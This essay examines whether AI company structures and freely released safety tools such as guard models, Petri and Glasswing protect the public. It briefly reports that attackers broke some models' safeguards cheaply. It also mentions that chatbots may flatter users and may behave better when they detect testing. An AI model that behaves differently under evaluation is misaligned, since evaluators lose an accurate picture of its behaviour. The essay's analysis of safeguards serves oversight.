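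In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI reports attacking four companies' models itself, under identical conditions, to find out how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It broke the safeguards on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but those on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held.

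This result is harder to dismiss than the grades, since Google could easily have afforded better safeguards. But the US government had given Anthropic and OpenAI another reason to strengthen theirs, one that any company would respond to, whatever its structure. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release in June, citing national security, and later restricted OpenAI's Sol model.

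### Promises that cost money

The companies look more alike on promises that could force them to give up revenue. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach a dangerous level. Of the four, only Anthropic and OpenAI have a public purpose. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the retreat as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement. We would also expect this retreat from the launch table above, because a company that waits alone loses money whoever appoints its directors.

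Lévesque reaches a similar conclusion in her November 2026 report for the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the industry. She writes that Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic start from the idea that AI is too important to leave to purely corporate incentives, but end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". In *Coming Soon*, her summary of the report, Lévesque (2026) expects stock market listings to make this worse, but adds that they give campaigners new tools, such as shareholder activism and the stricter disclosure rules for listed companies.

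Lévesque's phrase "any tensions" is too strong, since Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms at some cost and OpenAI twice paused work on its most capable models. The broader point is more convincing, because neither company had to withdraw a product that was earning money. Still, similar behavior doesn't prove that structure has no effect, since OpenAI might have conceded more to its investors without the Foundation.

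The companies also differ in who has the formal power to stop a release, which could matter in an emergency. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that at OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The Foundation's safety committee can overrule that decision. The Future of Life Institute couldn't establish which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can stop a release without the executives' agreement.

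### Why the grades can't show cause

Founders usually choose their company's structure, and those who choose a public purpose may be the ones who would have been careful anyway. Suppose ten people each start a homework chatbot company. Only five care enough about unhappy teenagers to build a crisis check, and they would build one under any legal form. Those five also prefer the PBC form and register as PBCs. A survey would find a crisis check at all five PBCs and at none of the ordinary companies, even though the legal form changed nothing.

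Anthropic is especially hard to interpret for this reason. Its founders left OpenAI with strong views about safety and could design whatever structure they wanted. OpenAI had less choice. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor interviewed by Gioino (2026) in *Harvard Law*, points out that nobody would have picked OpenAI's structure for a company that needed to raise so much money, and that OpenAI is stuck with it because it began as a nonprofit. OpenAI is therefore a slightly better test of structure than Anthropic, and its score is closer to Google's.

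Not all safety-minded founders want outsiders to have the power to overrule investors. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati both left OpenAI to start their own companies, and neither gave outsiders that power.

Comparing a company's scores before and after it changes structure avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's score rose by 0.18 in the year it restructured, but in the same period it faced new safety laws and lawsuits over users' deaths, which could also explain the rise. xAI gave up its benefit status in May 2024, and its score was still 1.23 fourteen months later. It fell to 0.65 over the following year, when Grok flooded X with sexualized images and xAI, for the first time, didn't answer the institute's questionnaire. The loss of benefit status more than a year before the drop is a poor explanation for it.

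Ideally, researchers would assign company structures at random, but nobody will do that with AI developers. Some older industries come closer to such an experiment because they have thousands of organizations with different kinds of owners, and chance plays a larger part in which organization a customer uses.

### Why buyers might trust a nonprofit

In Akerlof's used-car market, sellers profit from defects that buyers can't see. Henry Hansmann, a law professor, argued in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) that a nonprofit has less to gain from hiding such defects. It may earn a surplus and pay reasonable salaries, but it may not hand the surplus to the people who control it, a rule Hansmann called the nondistribution constraint. He expected the rule to be most useful where buyers can't judge what they are getting, often because one person pays and someone else receives the service.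 For example, a donor who pays for food aid abroad doesn't see whether it arrives. A parent who pays for a daughter's chatbot is in a similar position, because the parent doesn't see the conversations.

The economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer modeled the idea formally in *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs* (2001). In their model, a nonprofit's founder can take its surplus only as perks, such as a pleasant office or short hours, which are worth less to her than cash.

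Suppose the founder of the homework company could secretly drop the $5 million crisis check, and that guilt and the fear of being caught would bother her as much as losing $3 million. If she could pocket the savings, she would come out $2 million ahead and drop the check. In a nonprofit, she could only spend the savings on perks worth 40 cents on the dollar to her, so she would keep the check because the $2 million benefit wouldn't make up for the guilt and fear. Parents who understand this will pay more for her chatbot if the company is a nonprofit, so even a completely selfish founder might choose to run one.

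OpenAI and Anthropic get little of this benefit because, as PBCs, they can pay profits to stockholders, and many of their employees own stock. Only the bodies above them resemble Hansmann's nonprofits. OpenAI's old profit cap was a weak form of the constraint on those nonprofits. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, doubts that such caps change investors' behavior. Large technology companies often invest in AI developers to get early access to new technology or to win customers for their own products, and a cap on returns doesn't limit those gains. Other owners can profit when the developer signs contracts with companies they are connected to. Weiss adds that a cap can discourage safety spending, because owners who can't share in large future gains have less reason to give up money today for a safer product later.

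The theory also covers only part of the conflict between profit and safety. It explains why a nonprofit would be less likely to cheat its own customers. The women whose photographs Grok altered weren't xAI's customers, and a nonprofit that wanted to please its users could have harmed those women too.

### What happened in nursing homes

Nursing homes fit Hansmann's description well. Residents are often too ill to complain, and relatives see only what happens during visits. The United States has about 15,000 nursing homes, of which most are for-profit and a large minority are nonprofit. The government records what happens to many patients in these homes.

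In 2009, Vikram Comondore and colleagues published a review in the BMJ of 82 studies comparing nonprofit and for-profit nursing homes. All the statistically significant differences favored nonprofit homes in 40 studies and for-profit homes in three. The other studies had less consistent results. In the combined data, nonprofit homes had 11% more staff or better-qualified staff. Their residents also had 9% lower odds of pressure sores, which develop when someone lies too long in one position. If 80 of every 1,000 residents in for-profit homes had sores, about 73 would in nonprofit homes. Nonprofit homes also used physical restraints less and had fewer inspection violations, but those differences could have been due to chance.

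Most of these studies only compared existing homes, so their results may partly reflect healthier or richer patients choosing nonprofits. A 2013 study by David Grabowski and colleagues addressed this by using distance to compare Americans who entered a nursing home after a hospital stay. Patients tend to go to a nearby home, and whether the closer one is nonprofit or for-profit should have little to do with how sick they are, so this comparison is closer to random assignment. Patients in nonprofit homes went back to hospital less often within 30 days and improved more in mobility, pain and everyday functioning.

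Shin-Yi Chou's 2002 study tests Hansmann's explanation more directly. Chou compared nursing home residents who had a visit from a spouse or child within a month of admission with those who didn't. For-profit homes did worse than nonprofits mainly among residents without such a visit, for whom a home could most easily get away with poor care. Those residents are in much the same position as the girl with the homework chatbot, whose parents don't know what she types.

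A stronger profit motive seems to do more damage. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2024), Atul Gupta and colleagues studied American nursing homes bought by private equity firms, which typically borrow money to buy a business and aim to resell it at a profit within a few years. They compared the same homes before and after a purchase and, like Grabowski and colleagues, used distance to account for how patients choose homes. Private equity ownership raised the death rate of short-stay patients by 11%. If 150 of every 1,000 such patients would otherwise have died within three months, about 17 more would die. Staffing and compliance with care standards also fell. The homes attracted healthier patients after the purchase, so a simple comparison of death rates would have understated the harm.

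Private equity firms bought many of these homes from other for-profit owners, so the study is better evidence about the effect of how hard owners push for profit than about nonprofits. Together with the reviews, it is still good evidence that ownership affects quality buyers can't see. But the quality gap between ordinary for-profit and nonprofit homes is modest, even though nonprofit homes have no stockholders. A PBC has stockholders, so there is little reason to expect a bigger effect from PBC status alone.

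### Foundations, Veeva and Mozilla

Large companies owned by charitable foundations are closer in scale to OpenAI. They are common in northern Europe and tend to be patient. Steen Thomsen and colleagues found in 2018 that foundation-owned companies in Denmark replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter published by the Harvard Law Review in 2025, summarizes two conditions under which foundation ownership seems to work. The foundation's directors need some separation from the company's managers and must think of themselves as owners. OpenAI has little separation, since nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Anthropic's trustees are more separate but serve one-year terms, which may be too short for them to feel like owners, according to the chapter.

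A company can be patient about profits and still show little concern for outsiders. A charitable foundation holds about 94% of the German engineering company Bosch, which has no outside investors pressing it for quick returns. But Bosch supplied engine software that Volkswagen and other carmakers used to cheat emissions tests, and the people who breathed the extra pollution had no say. German prosecutors fined Bosch €90 million in 2019 for negligently failing to supervise the work.

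Listed PBCs have a shorter record. In 2021, Veeva, which sells software to drug companies, became the first listed company to convert to a PBC, with about 99% of the votes cast in favor. Its annual revenue grew from about $1.5 billion to $2.7 billion over the next four years. Investors had little reason to object to the change, because one of Veeva's stated public benefits is making the industries it serves more productive, which is also what its customers pay for. Its experience therefore doesn't show what a PBC does when its public benefit conflicts with sales. The study of 19 listed PBCs described earlier doesn't show this either, because it compared the companies' charters, not their behavior.

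Mozilla has faced a conflict between profit and its public purpose. The nonprofit Mozilla Foundation, whose mission is to keep the internet open and protect users' privacy, owns the company that makes the Firefox browser. In 2019 the company turned on protection against advertising trackers by default for all Firefox users. An advertising business would be slow to adopt such a safeguard, so this is some evidence that the structure works.

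But Mozilla also needs money. Its finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, testified in 2025 that Firefox brings in about 90% of the company's revenue, and that about 85% of this comes from Google, which pays to be the browser's default search engine. That means roughly three quarters of Mozilla's income came from a rival. Muhlheim was testifying against a proposal to ban such payments, after a judge had found that Google used them to protect an illegal monopoly. Although Mozilla is a nonprofit devoted to an open internet, it defended the payments because it might not survive without them. OpenAI and Anthropic similarly depend on the companies that supply their money and computing power.

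### The Ben & Jerry's argument

Most critics worry that mission guardians will give in to pressure. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) argues that guardians may also push the mission too far, which can harm investors and achieve the opposite of what the guardians wanted. Guardians answer to nobody, and because "benefiting society" can mean almost anything, a company can't reward them for doing it well.

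Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to give the business its own board. Independent directors who chose their own successors would control the board and could overrule Unilever to protect the company's "social mission" and "brand integrity". Unilever kept control of finances and operations. For about twenty years, the two sides settled their disagreements in private.

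In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's board announced that it would not renew the license of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel, because it considered sales there inconsistent with the social mission. Unilever objected. Customers organized boycotts in response, several American states sold their Unilever holdings, and the dispute went to court. In 2022, Unilever gave the Israeli company what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, which was the opposite of what the board had intended. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025.

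The harm to investors is less certain than it looks. Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week, and its market value dropped by between $20 billion and $26 billion over the following months, according to Gioino. But Unilever also warned investors about rising costs in that first week, and its failed £50 billion bid for another company's consumer health business sent the shares down again in January 2022. The states' sales came to almost $1 billion, small compared with the total loss. Fried discloses that he has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

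Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023. They think the directors acted at least partly out of concern for safety, but Altman stayed and some of the most safety-minded researchers later left to start potential competitors. But Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review found the board acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not because of worries about safety. If so, the episode shows a board losing a fight with its chief executive, which can happen in any company. It also isn't clear that the mission suffered overall. The attorneys general could demand conditions in 2025 only because a nonprofit still controlled OpenAI, and the Foundation's safety committee has since formally delayed two models.

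Both failures also fit the opposite explanation, that the guardians had too little power. The Ben & Jerry's directors lost because Unilever controlled the finances and bypassed the board. OpenAI's directors lost because the staff threatened to leave. If so, the remedy would be to give guardians more power, or enough support inside the company to use the powers they have.

Fried and Reiter count only three companies with guardians of this kind, and the third, Anthropic, hasn't had a comparable crisis. The number is so small partly because they leave out Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, which have no outside investors, and the chocolate maker Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk, whose controlling bodies have missions that mostly agree with investors' interests. This is reasonable for a study of severe conflict, but it also selects the companies most likely to break down. Three cases can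 show that a failure is possible but not how often it will happen, and Ben & Jerry's went two decades without a public one.

Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's arrangement, in which a large enough supermajority of stockholders can dismiss the trustees. Fried told Gioino that trustees who know this will "back off" when investors strongly object. This protects investors by weakening the trust. For example, if trustees at the homework company want the six-week launch delay but stockholders can dismiss them, the trustees may ask for only one week. Fried and Reiter accept that such trustees are more likely to do too little.

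Since Anthropic's listing, outside investors can't use this power without the founders' agreement. The trustees therefore have more to fear from the founders, whom they are supposed to supervise, than from outside investors.

The paper's most useful warning for regulators applies beyond the ice cream business. Fried and Reiter expect few companies to adopt strong guardians voluntarily, and they argue that guardians at one or two companies will do little good if rivals without guardians take the opportunities those companies refuse.

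### Staff and suppliers who own stock

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the way listed companies lose their social commitments over time, which they attribute to the threat of a takeover. Suppose a buyer offers the homework company's stockholders an extra $5 a share and plans to scrap the crisis check. A stockholder with 100 shares would gain $500. She might be willing to give up $2,000 to save the check, but if her decision has only a one in 100,000 chance of changing the outcome, refusing is worth two cents to her. She sells, and so do others like her. Directors who want to keep their jobs anticipate this and scrap the check themselves.

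OpenAI and Anthropic have largely closed off that route, because their stockholders can't hand control to a buyer on their own. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that both companies solved the wrong problem, because the greater pressure comes from "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who also have a large stake in future profits. AI developers need scarce researchers and a lot of computing power, so superstakeholders can do serious damage by leaving or withholding what they supply. In November 2023, Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and main supplier of computing power, and its offer to hire OpenAI's staff made their threat to quit believable. Many of the staff also had money at risk, since they were due to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

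Weiss also argues that even a guardian who has nothing to gain personally and cares only about the public may accept the supplier's terms if the company would otherwise run out of money or computing power, because a failed company can't do the public any good. Guardians also know less than the managers who brief them, so they may not be able to tell whether the danger is real.

Employees' stakes can be large compared with their salaries. If a six-week delay cut the homework company's $300 million value by $40 million, an engineer with $150,000 of its stock would lose about $20,000. She might still support the delay. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI over safety, and Meta's staff fought for parental controls, although both companies pay many employees partly in stock. The argument is therefore better at predicting what a whole workforce will do in a crisis than what any one person will do.

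Weiss also worries that unusual structures will deter the investors and talent that careful AI development needs. Anthropic's listing is strong evidence against that fear, at least for a company growing so fast, because investors bought its stock despite having almost no say in how the company is run.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* recommends that companies wanting to keep their mission consider everyone who is paid in stock, not just traditional investors. The homework company could, for example, give the people who approve launches a flat salary, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of the building contractor. It would then have to persuade them to stay when a rival offered them shares.

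## Does giving safety tools away protect the public?

A public purpose binds only the company that adopts it. The second proposed remedy, selective free release, could also protect people who use a competitor's products, because any chatbot maker can install a safety tool that another company gives away.

### What companies give away, and why

| Free tool | Giver and first release | What it does |
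|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and gpt-oss-safeguard | Meta (2023), Google (2024) and OpenAI (2025) | Guard models, which screen what goes into or comes out of another model |
| PhotoDNA | Microsoft (2009) | Compares images with a list of known child abuse images |
| SynthID | Google (text version, 2024) | Hides a mark in AI-generated content and detects it later |
| Petri | Anthropic (2025) | Tests a chatbot in simulated conversations and scores the results |
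| Glasswing | Anthropic (2026) | Lets selected defenders use a powerful model to find flaws in software |

Companies don't give away the products that earn money or their records of real conversations, but the safety tools they release can be nearly as good as the ones they use internally. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the free tool as a version of an internal one called Safety Reasoner, and the two scored about equally on two public tests.

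A company loses little by giving a safety tool away. Copying software is almost free, and even an excellent check for users in crisis wins few customers, because parents can't see how good it is. A chatbot maker also gains a little when its rivals' products stop harming children and drawing bad press.

Companies also benefit more directly from giving tools away. Outside developers find faults in a free tool, and a widely used tool can become the standard that other companies have to follow. A free safety filter also makes it easier for businesses to build on a company's models, which is probably one reason Meta offers Llama Guard alongside its Llama models. Anthropic acknowledges in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its free security scans cover software that supports much of its own infrastructure. A company that gives tools away can also tell legislators that the industry is solving the problem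 without new laws, though there is no direct evidence that this motivated any of these releases.

### From a message to a verdict

Suppose the homework company installs gpt-oss-safeguard as its crisis check, and the girl writes that she wants to hurt herself. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with the nonprofit ROOST, recommends a process that would work roughly like this:

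1. A small, fast filter reads every message and picks out any that might concern self-harm.
2. The company's software sends those messages to the guard model, together with a written policy. The policy gives instructions, defines its terms, explains what to flag and what to leave alone, and adds a few short examples of close cases. It might count the girl's message as a cry for help and "this algebra is killing me" as an ordinary complaint.
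3. The guard reasons through the policy and returns a verdict, such as 1 for a cry for help and 0 for anything else. It can also give the number of the rule it applied and a sentence of explanation.
4. The company's software acts on the verdict. It could stop the tutor's reply and show the number of a crisis line, or pass an unclear case to a human reviewer.

OpenAI supplies only the guard for the third step and lets developers decide "how, if at all," to use its conclusions. A company could install the guard and record every conclusion without acting on any of them.

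Llama Guard and ShieldGemma come with built-in definitions of unsafe content. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the homework company could change the definition in an afternoon by editing the policy. OpenAI's guide suggests a policy of 400 to 600 tokens (very roughly 300 to 450 words), because the guard misses close cases when the policy has too little detail and becomes less reliable when it has too much. Giving the guard several policies at once also makes it slightly less accurate.

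The guard is free to download, but a company must pay for the computing power to run it. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of its total computing power in some recent launches. It limits the expense by using small filters first, as in the example, and by checking some messages after the reply has gone out. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labeled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, but the homework company would have to collect those examples itself.

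### False alarms and misses

Every guard misses some messages it should flag and flags some it shouldn't, and reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other. Suppose the homework chatbot receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 100 are real cries for help (these numbers are invented).

| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Cries for help caught | 80 | 95 |
| Cries for help missed | 20 | 5 |
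| False alarms | 100 | 2,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 44% | 5% |

The better setting depends on what the company does after an alarm. If it only shows a crisis line number, a false alarm puzzles a student for a few seconds, so the strict setting is clearly better. If a trained person spends three minutes on each alarm, the lenient setting takes nine hours of work a day and the strict one about 105. A company that won't pay for those hours will choose the lenient setting and miss 15 more cries for help every day.

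Researchers usually combine both kinds of mistake in an F1 score. As the August 2026 benchmark *TRACE* (2026) sets out,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of alarms that are real and recall is the share of real cases that the guard catches. A perfect guard scores 1. In the example, the lenient setting scores 0.57 and the strict one only 0.09, even though the strict one misses far fewer teenagers. A high F1 score is therefore a poor reason to choose a crisis check.

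### How accurate are the free guards?

A guard's measured accuracy depends heavily on the test. *Omni-UBench* (2026) ran a range of guards on several public test sets. Their average F1 score was 0.91 on BeaverTails but 0.65 on ToxicChat, which consists of questions that real users asked an open-source chatbot. Individual guards ranged from 0.36 to 0.84 on ToxicChat. A company advertising its guard could make it look better by choosing which test to report.

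In one comparison in *CourtGuard* (2026), the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard judged 92% of items correctly. It caught about 90% of the harmful ones, and about 90% of its alarms were right. ShieldGemma was nearly useless against the same attacks, with an F1 score of 0.056. A parent told only that a chatbot had "a guard model from a leading company" would not know which of these results to expect.

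False alarms vary just as widely. In the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary questions, such as mathematics problems and programming tasks. In *Exstill* (2026), gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 90.5% of a thousand much harder prompts, which seem toxic but are meant to be harmless. These are different guards, so the figures don't show that one is better, but they do show how much the material matters. A guard in a homework app may allow every algebra question but block a biology student who asks how an overdose damages the liver. A better-written policy might remove some of those false alarms.

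*Exstill* also compared guards in English and five other languages. Llama Guard 4 trailed a guard one third its size by 13 to 15 F1 points (out of 100) in English, and by more in the other languages. OpenAI has tested gpt-oss-safeguard in several languages, but only as a chatbot. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* notes that these tests don't directly assess how well the model classifies content under a policy. If the girl writes to her tutor in Spanish or Vietnamese, the homework company can't assume that the English results apply.

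Three of these papers, *CourtGuard*, *SingProbe* and *Exstill*, introduce guards or methods that compete with the free ones, so their developers had a reason to pick tests on which the older guards do badly. In addition, most public test sets consist of single questions and answers, but OpenAI's own safeguards were weakest in long conversations.

Still, outsiders can run these comparisons only because the companies released the guards. Anyone can download gpt-oss-safeguard, test it on a thousand messages and publish the miss rate without asking OpenAI. This makes a free guard much easier to verify than the private check in the first example. But a researcher can't tell from outside whether the homework company has switched the guard on, what policy it wrote, or what it does with the verdicts.

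Petri comes closer to testing a whole product. One AI model plays the user over many exchanges, and another scores the transcript for problems such as flattery, deception and encouraging delusions. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025, along with a trial on 14 models. A tool like this could have given OpenAI the sycophancy test it lacked in April 2025. However, the scoring model makes mistakes, and a chatbot may behave better if it detects that it is being tested.

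SynthID, Google's hidden mark for AI-generated content, has a narrower use. Google's researchers reported in *Nature* in 2024 that a trial on about 20 million Gemini answers found no loss of quality from the mark. Thorough rewriting or translation weakens the mark in text, and the detector can't recognize content from a company that never added it. The companies least careful with their image generators are probably the least likely to add it.

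### PhotoDNA and ROOST

PhotoDNA is the oldest of these free tools and probably the most successful. It turns each image into a code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known child abuse images. Nobody can rebuild an image from its hash, so companies can share lists of hashes without sharing the images.

The first version of PhotoDNA was free, but according to Microsoft, companies needed "time, money and technical expertise" to run it and keep it up to date. More than 70 companies and organizations used it anyway, including Facebook and Twitter. In 2015 Microsoft began to offer it as a free online service so that smaller companies could use it. *PhotoDNA leads fight against child sex abuse imagery*, an undated article on the website of the child protection nonprofit Thorn, reports that more than 100 companies had received the tool. They include some of the largest platforms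 in the world, but 100 is a small number for a free tool against a crime that almost everyone condemns.

Matching images against a list, as PhotoDNA does, is also easier than checking for a crisis, because nobody can list every way a teenager might ask for help. PhotoDNA's main weakness is that it can't match an image that Grok created a minute ago, because that image isn't on the list. Even for tools that detect child abuse material, independent evidence on accuracy is still incomplete. In November 2026, ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* page announced new research to measure how well these tools work.

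ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a joint attempt to build such tools. Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025) names Alphabet, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord as its backers. According to François's *Launching ROOST*, it launched in Paris in February 2025 with $28 million. OpenAI alone took in that much about every six hours in the third quarter of 2026.

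ROOST's tools include Osprey, which applies a platform's rules to events as they happen and can send ambiguous ones to gpt-oss-safeguard. Khan (2025), in *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter*, stresses that each platform still makes its own policy decisions, so companies with very different rules can accept the tools, but ROOST can't require them to adopt good rules.

There are fewer free tools for chatbots, and they are newer. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offered ready-made teen safety policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, which would spare the homework company most of the writing in the second step above. But when ROOST and the Canadian research institute Mila (2026) announced a partnership that spring, they wrote that there was "little open, purpose-built tooling" for detecting harms specific to chatbots, which include the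 girl's problem.

The Next Web's *OpenAI open-sources teen safety policies for developers amid mounting lawsuits* reports that OpenAI published the policies after a year of lawsuits from families whose children had died after long conversations with ChatGPT. The timing suggests that publicity was part of the purpose. Policies published partly for publicity can still protect teenagers, but their release doesn't show how well ChatGPT itself protects its teenage users.

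### Glasswing's flaws and fixes

Anthropic's Glasswing program is the best available test of whether the benefits of donated safety tools reach the public, because Anthropic publishes counts at each step. The program began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos, as its trustees had reportedly advised.

After a month, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic. Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as an older Claude model had helped it find two versions earlier. Everyone who updates Firefox gets those repairs free. Most of the partners' other repairs are harder to check. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, Anthropic's public counts leave out flaws that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products.

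Those counts cover open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scans it and reports flaws to the maintainers. The dashboard of Anthropic (2026) gave these totals on November 2:

| Step | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
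| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported, and less than 2% of everything its models flagged. The rate was lower in June, when Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counted 97 fixes for 1,596 reports, or 6%. Some of the later reports were too recent for anyone to have fixed the flaws.

The security company VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, gives a lower count. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) finds only 217 fixes, and only 15 since September. Those numbers come from Anthropic's ledger, a list of individual findings that is separate from its dashboard. KIberblick explains that the dashboard counts every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while only 217 of those are marked "fixed" in the ledger. The dashboard's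 total was 421 in September, according to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. It rose by 208 in the two months in which the ledger's total rose by 15, so fixes are slow but haven't stalled.

VulnCheck also notes that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. That may be right, but the number would also be low if flaws were fixed before attackers learned of them.

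### Who does the repairs

Maintainers disagree about how useful Anthropic's reports are. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports and had assessed 34 by early November. Nineteen weren't vulnerabilities, six were minor ones and nine were undecided (Poireault, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, told Pogorelec that Anthropic's reports were "as good and sometimes better than what we get from people" (*Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, 2026).

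Outside testers agreed more with Arapov. They checked 97 serious findings from an early version of Anthropic's scanner and judged only one invalid, though 11 were duplicates. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a vulnerability. A tester asks whether the flaw is real, while a maintainer also asks whether an attacker could reach it and whether it is already known. Anthropic's 94.2% rate of confirmed flaws includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers won't fix. Anthropic's models also overrate the danger. Garrity reports that Claude rated 91.5% of findings critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same findings.

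The unpaid work this gift creates is a serious drawback. By May some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down so they had more time to write patches. In October, Anthropic started a free scanning service that sends projects that opt in reports no person has reviewed. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that Anthropic had found 29,000 possible flaws but had been able to review only about 6,000. The new service is faster, but it moves the checking from Anthropic, which can afford to pay for it, to maintainers who may be working in their evenings.

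Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page recommends the service for projects that already keep up with serious reports, and acknowledges that many projects are overwhelmed. This is sensible because another hundred reports wouldn't help an overworked volunteer, but it means the free help goes to the projects that need it least.

Paying customers repaired their software much sooner than open-source maintainers did. By late May, Anthropic's business customers had used a commercial scanning tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic says this is because businesses were repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The two groups' flaws may also have differed in difficulty, but the limit on repairs was clearly the number of people with time to make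 them.

AI can't yet do all of that work safely. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, write patches for six dangerous and complicated flaws. Both models had a low success rate. Their patches often closed only some of the routes an attacker could use, or changed how the program behaved. Six hard cases don't show how the models do on simple ones, but the results are a good reason to keep an engineer involved.

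Money for maintainers would probably help more than additional bug reports. Anthropic has partnered with a fund that helps maintainers handle these reports, and in June OpenAI began Patch the Planet, its own program for open-source projects (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*). The OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants could also pay for this maintenance.

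In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. The ledger partly addresses this complaint. Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding when it enters the ledger and reveals the details after the maintainers have had time to respond. Anyone can then check that the details match the hash, so Anthropic can't quietly rewrite a finding that turned out to be wrong. No chatbot maker keeps a comparable public record of its crisis check's failures.

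A patch protects no one until people install it, and Anthropic's dashboard can't show how many have done so. Car makers and safety officials faced the same problem decades ago with seat belts, which only work if people wear them.

### Volvo's seat belt

In 1959 the Swedish carmaker Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt, designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin. Volvo patented the design but let other carmakers use it for free. This is the best-known example of a company giving away a safety invention. The belt was an unusually good gift because it was cheap, worked well and needed almost no upkeep.

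American carmakers were slow to adopt Volvo's seat belt design. Most of their cars had only lap belts until a federal rule required shoulder belts in the front seats of new cars from 1968. Even when cars had belts, most people didn't wear them. In 1983, 24 years after Volvo introduced the design, only about 14% of American drivers wore a belt, according to surveys for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

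New York's law requiring people to wear seat belts took effect in December 1984, and other states soon followed. By 1987, 42% of drivers wore one. The rate reached 71% in 2000 and about 91% in 2024. Police campaigns and changing attitudes also contributed. But usage had barely been changing before it tripled within four years, and New Hampshire, the only state that still doesn't require adults to wear a belt, has long had one of the lowest rates.

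The comparison with chatbots isn't exact, because drivers have to fasten their belts on every trip, while a company can switch on a guard model once for all its users, without the girl having to do anything. Chatbot companies are therefore more like the carmakers of the 1960s than the drivers. Those carmakers could have fitted Volvo's belt without paying license fees, but mostly waited until the law required it. The free patent still made the law cheaper to obey, and free guard models could do the same for any legal duty to protect chatbot users.

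### Which companies free tools help

Defenders of free release are right that many small companies would otherwise have no safeguards. Givens, Ruane and Bhatia point out in *CDT Celebrates the Launch of the Open Source Tooling Initiative ROOST* that safety tools are expensive to build and need expertise that small and nonprofit platforms often lack. According to ROOST, one small team that now uses its tools is Kyodo.

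In the invented example, if a free guard and ready-made policies cut the yearly cost of the homework company's crisis check from $5 million to $1.5 million, the check would cost less than the $2 million it saves the company, and a manager who cared only about profit would approve it.

A ready-made safeguard can also change the decision about when to launch. If free tools let the homework company finish its safeguard in three weeks instead of six, the delay would cost about $20 million but save the company $24 million, so it would make more money by waiting.

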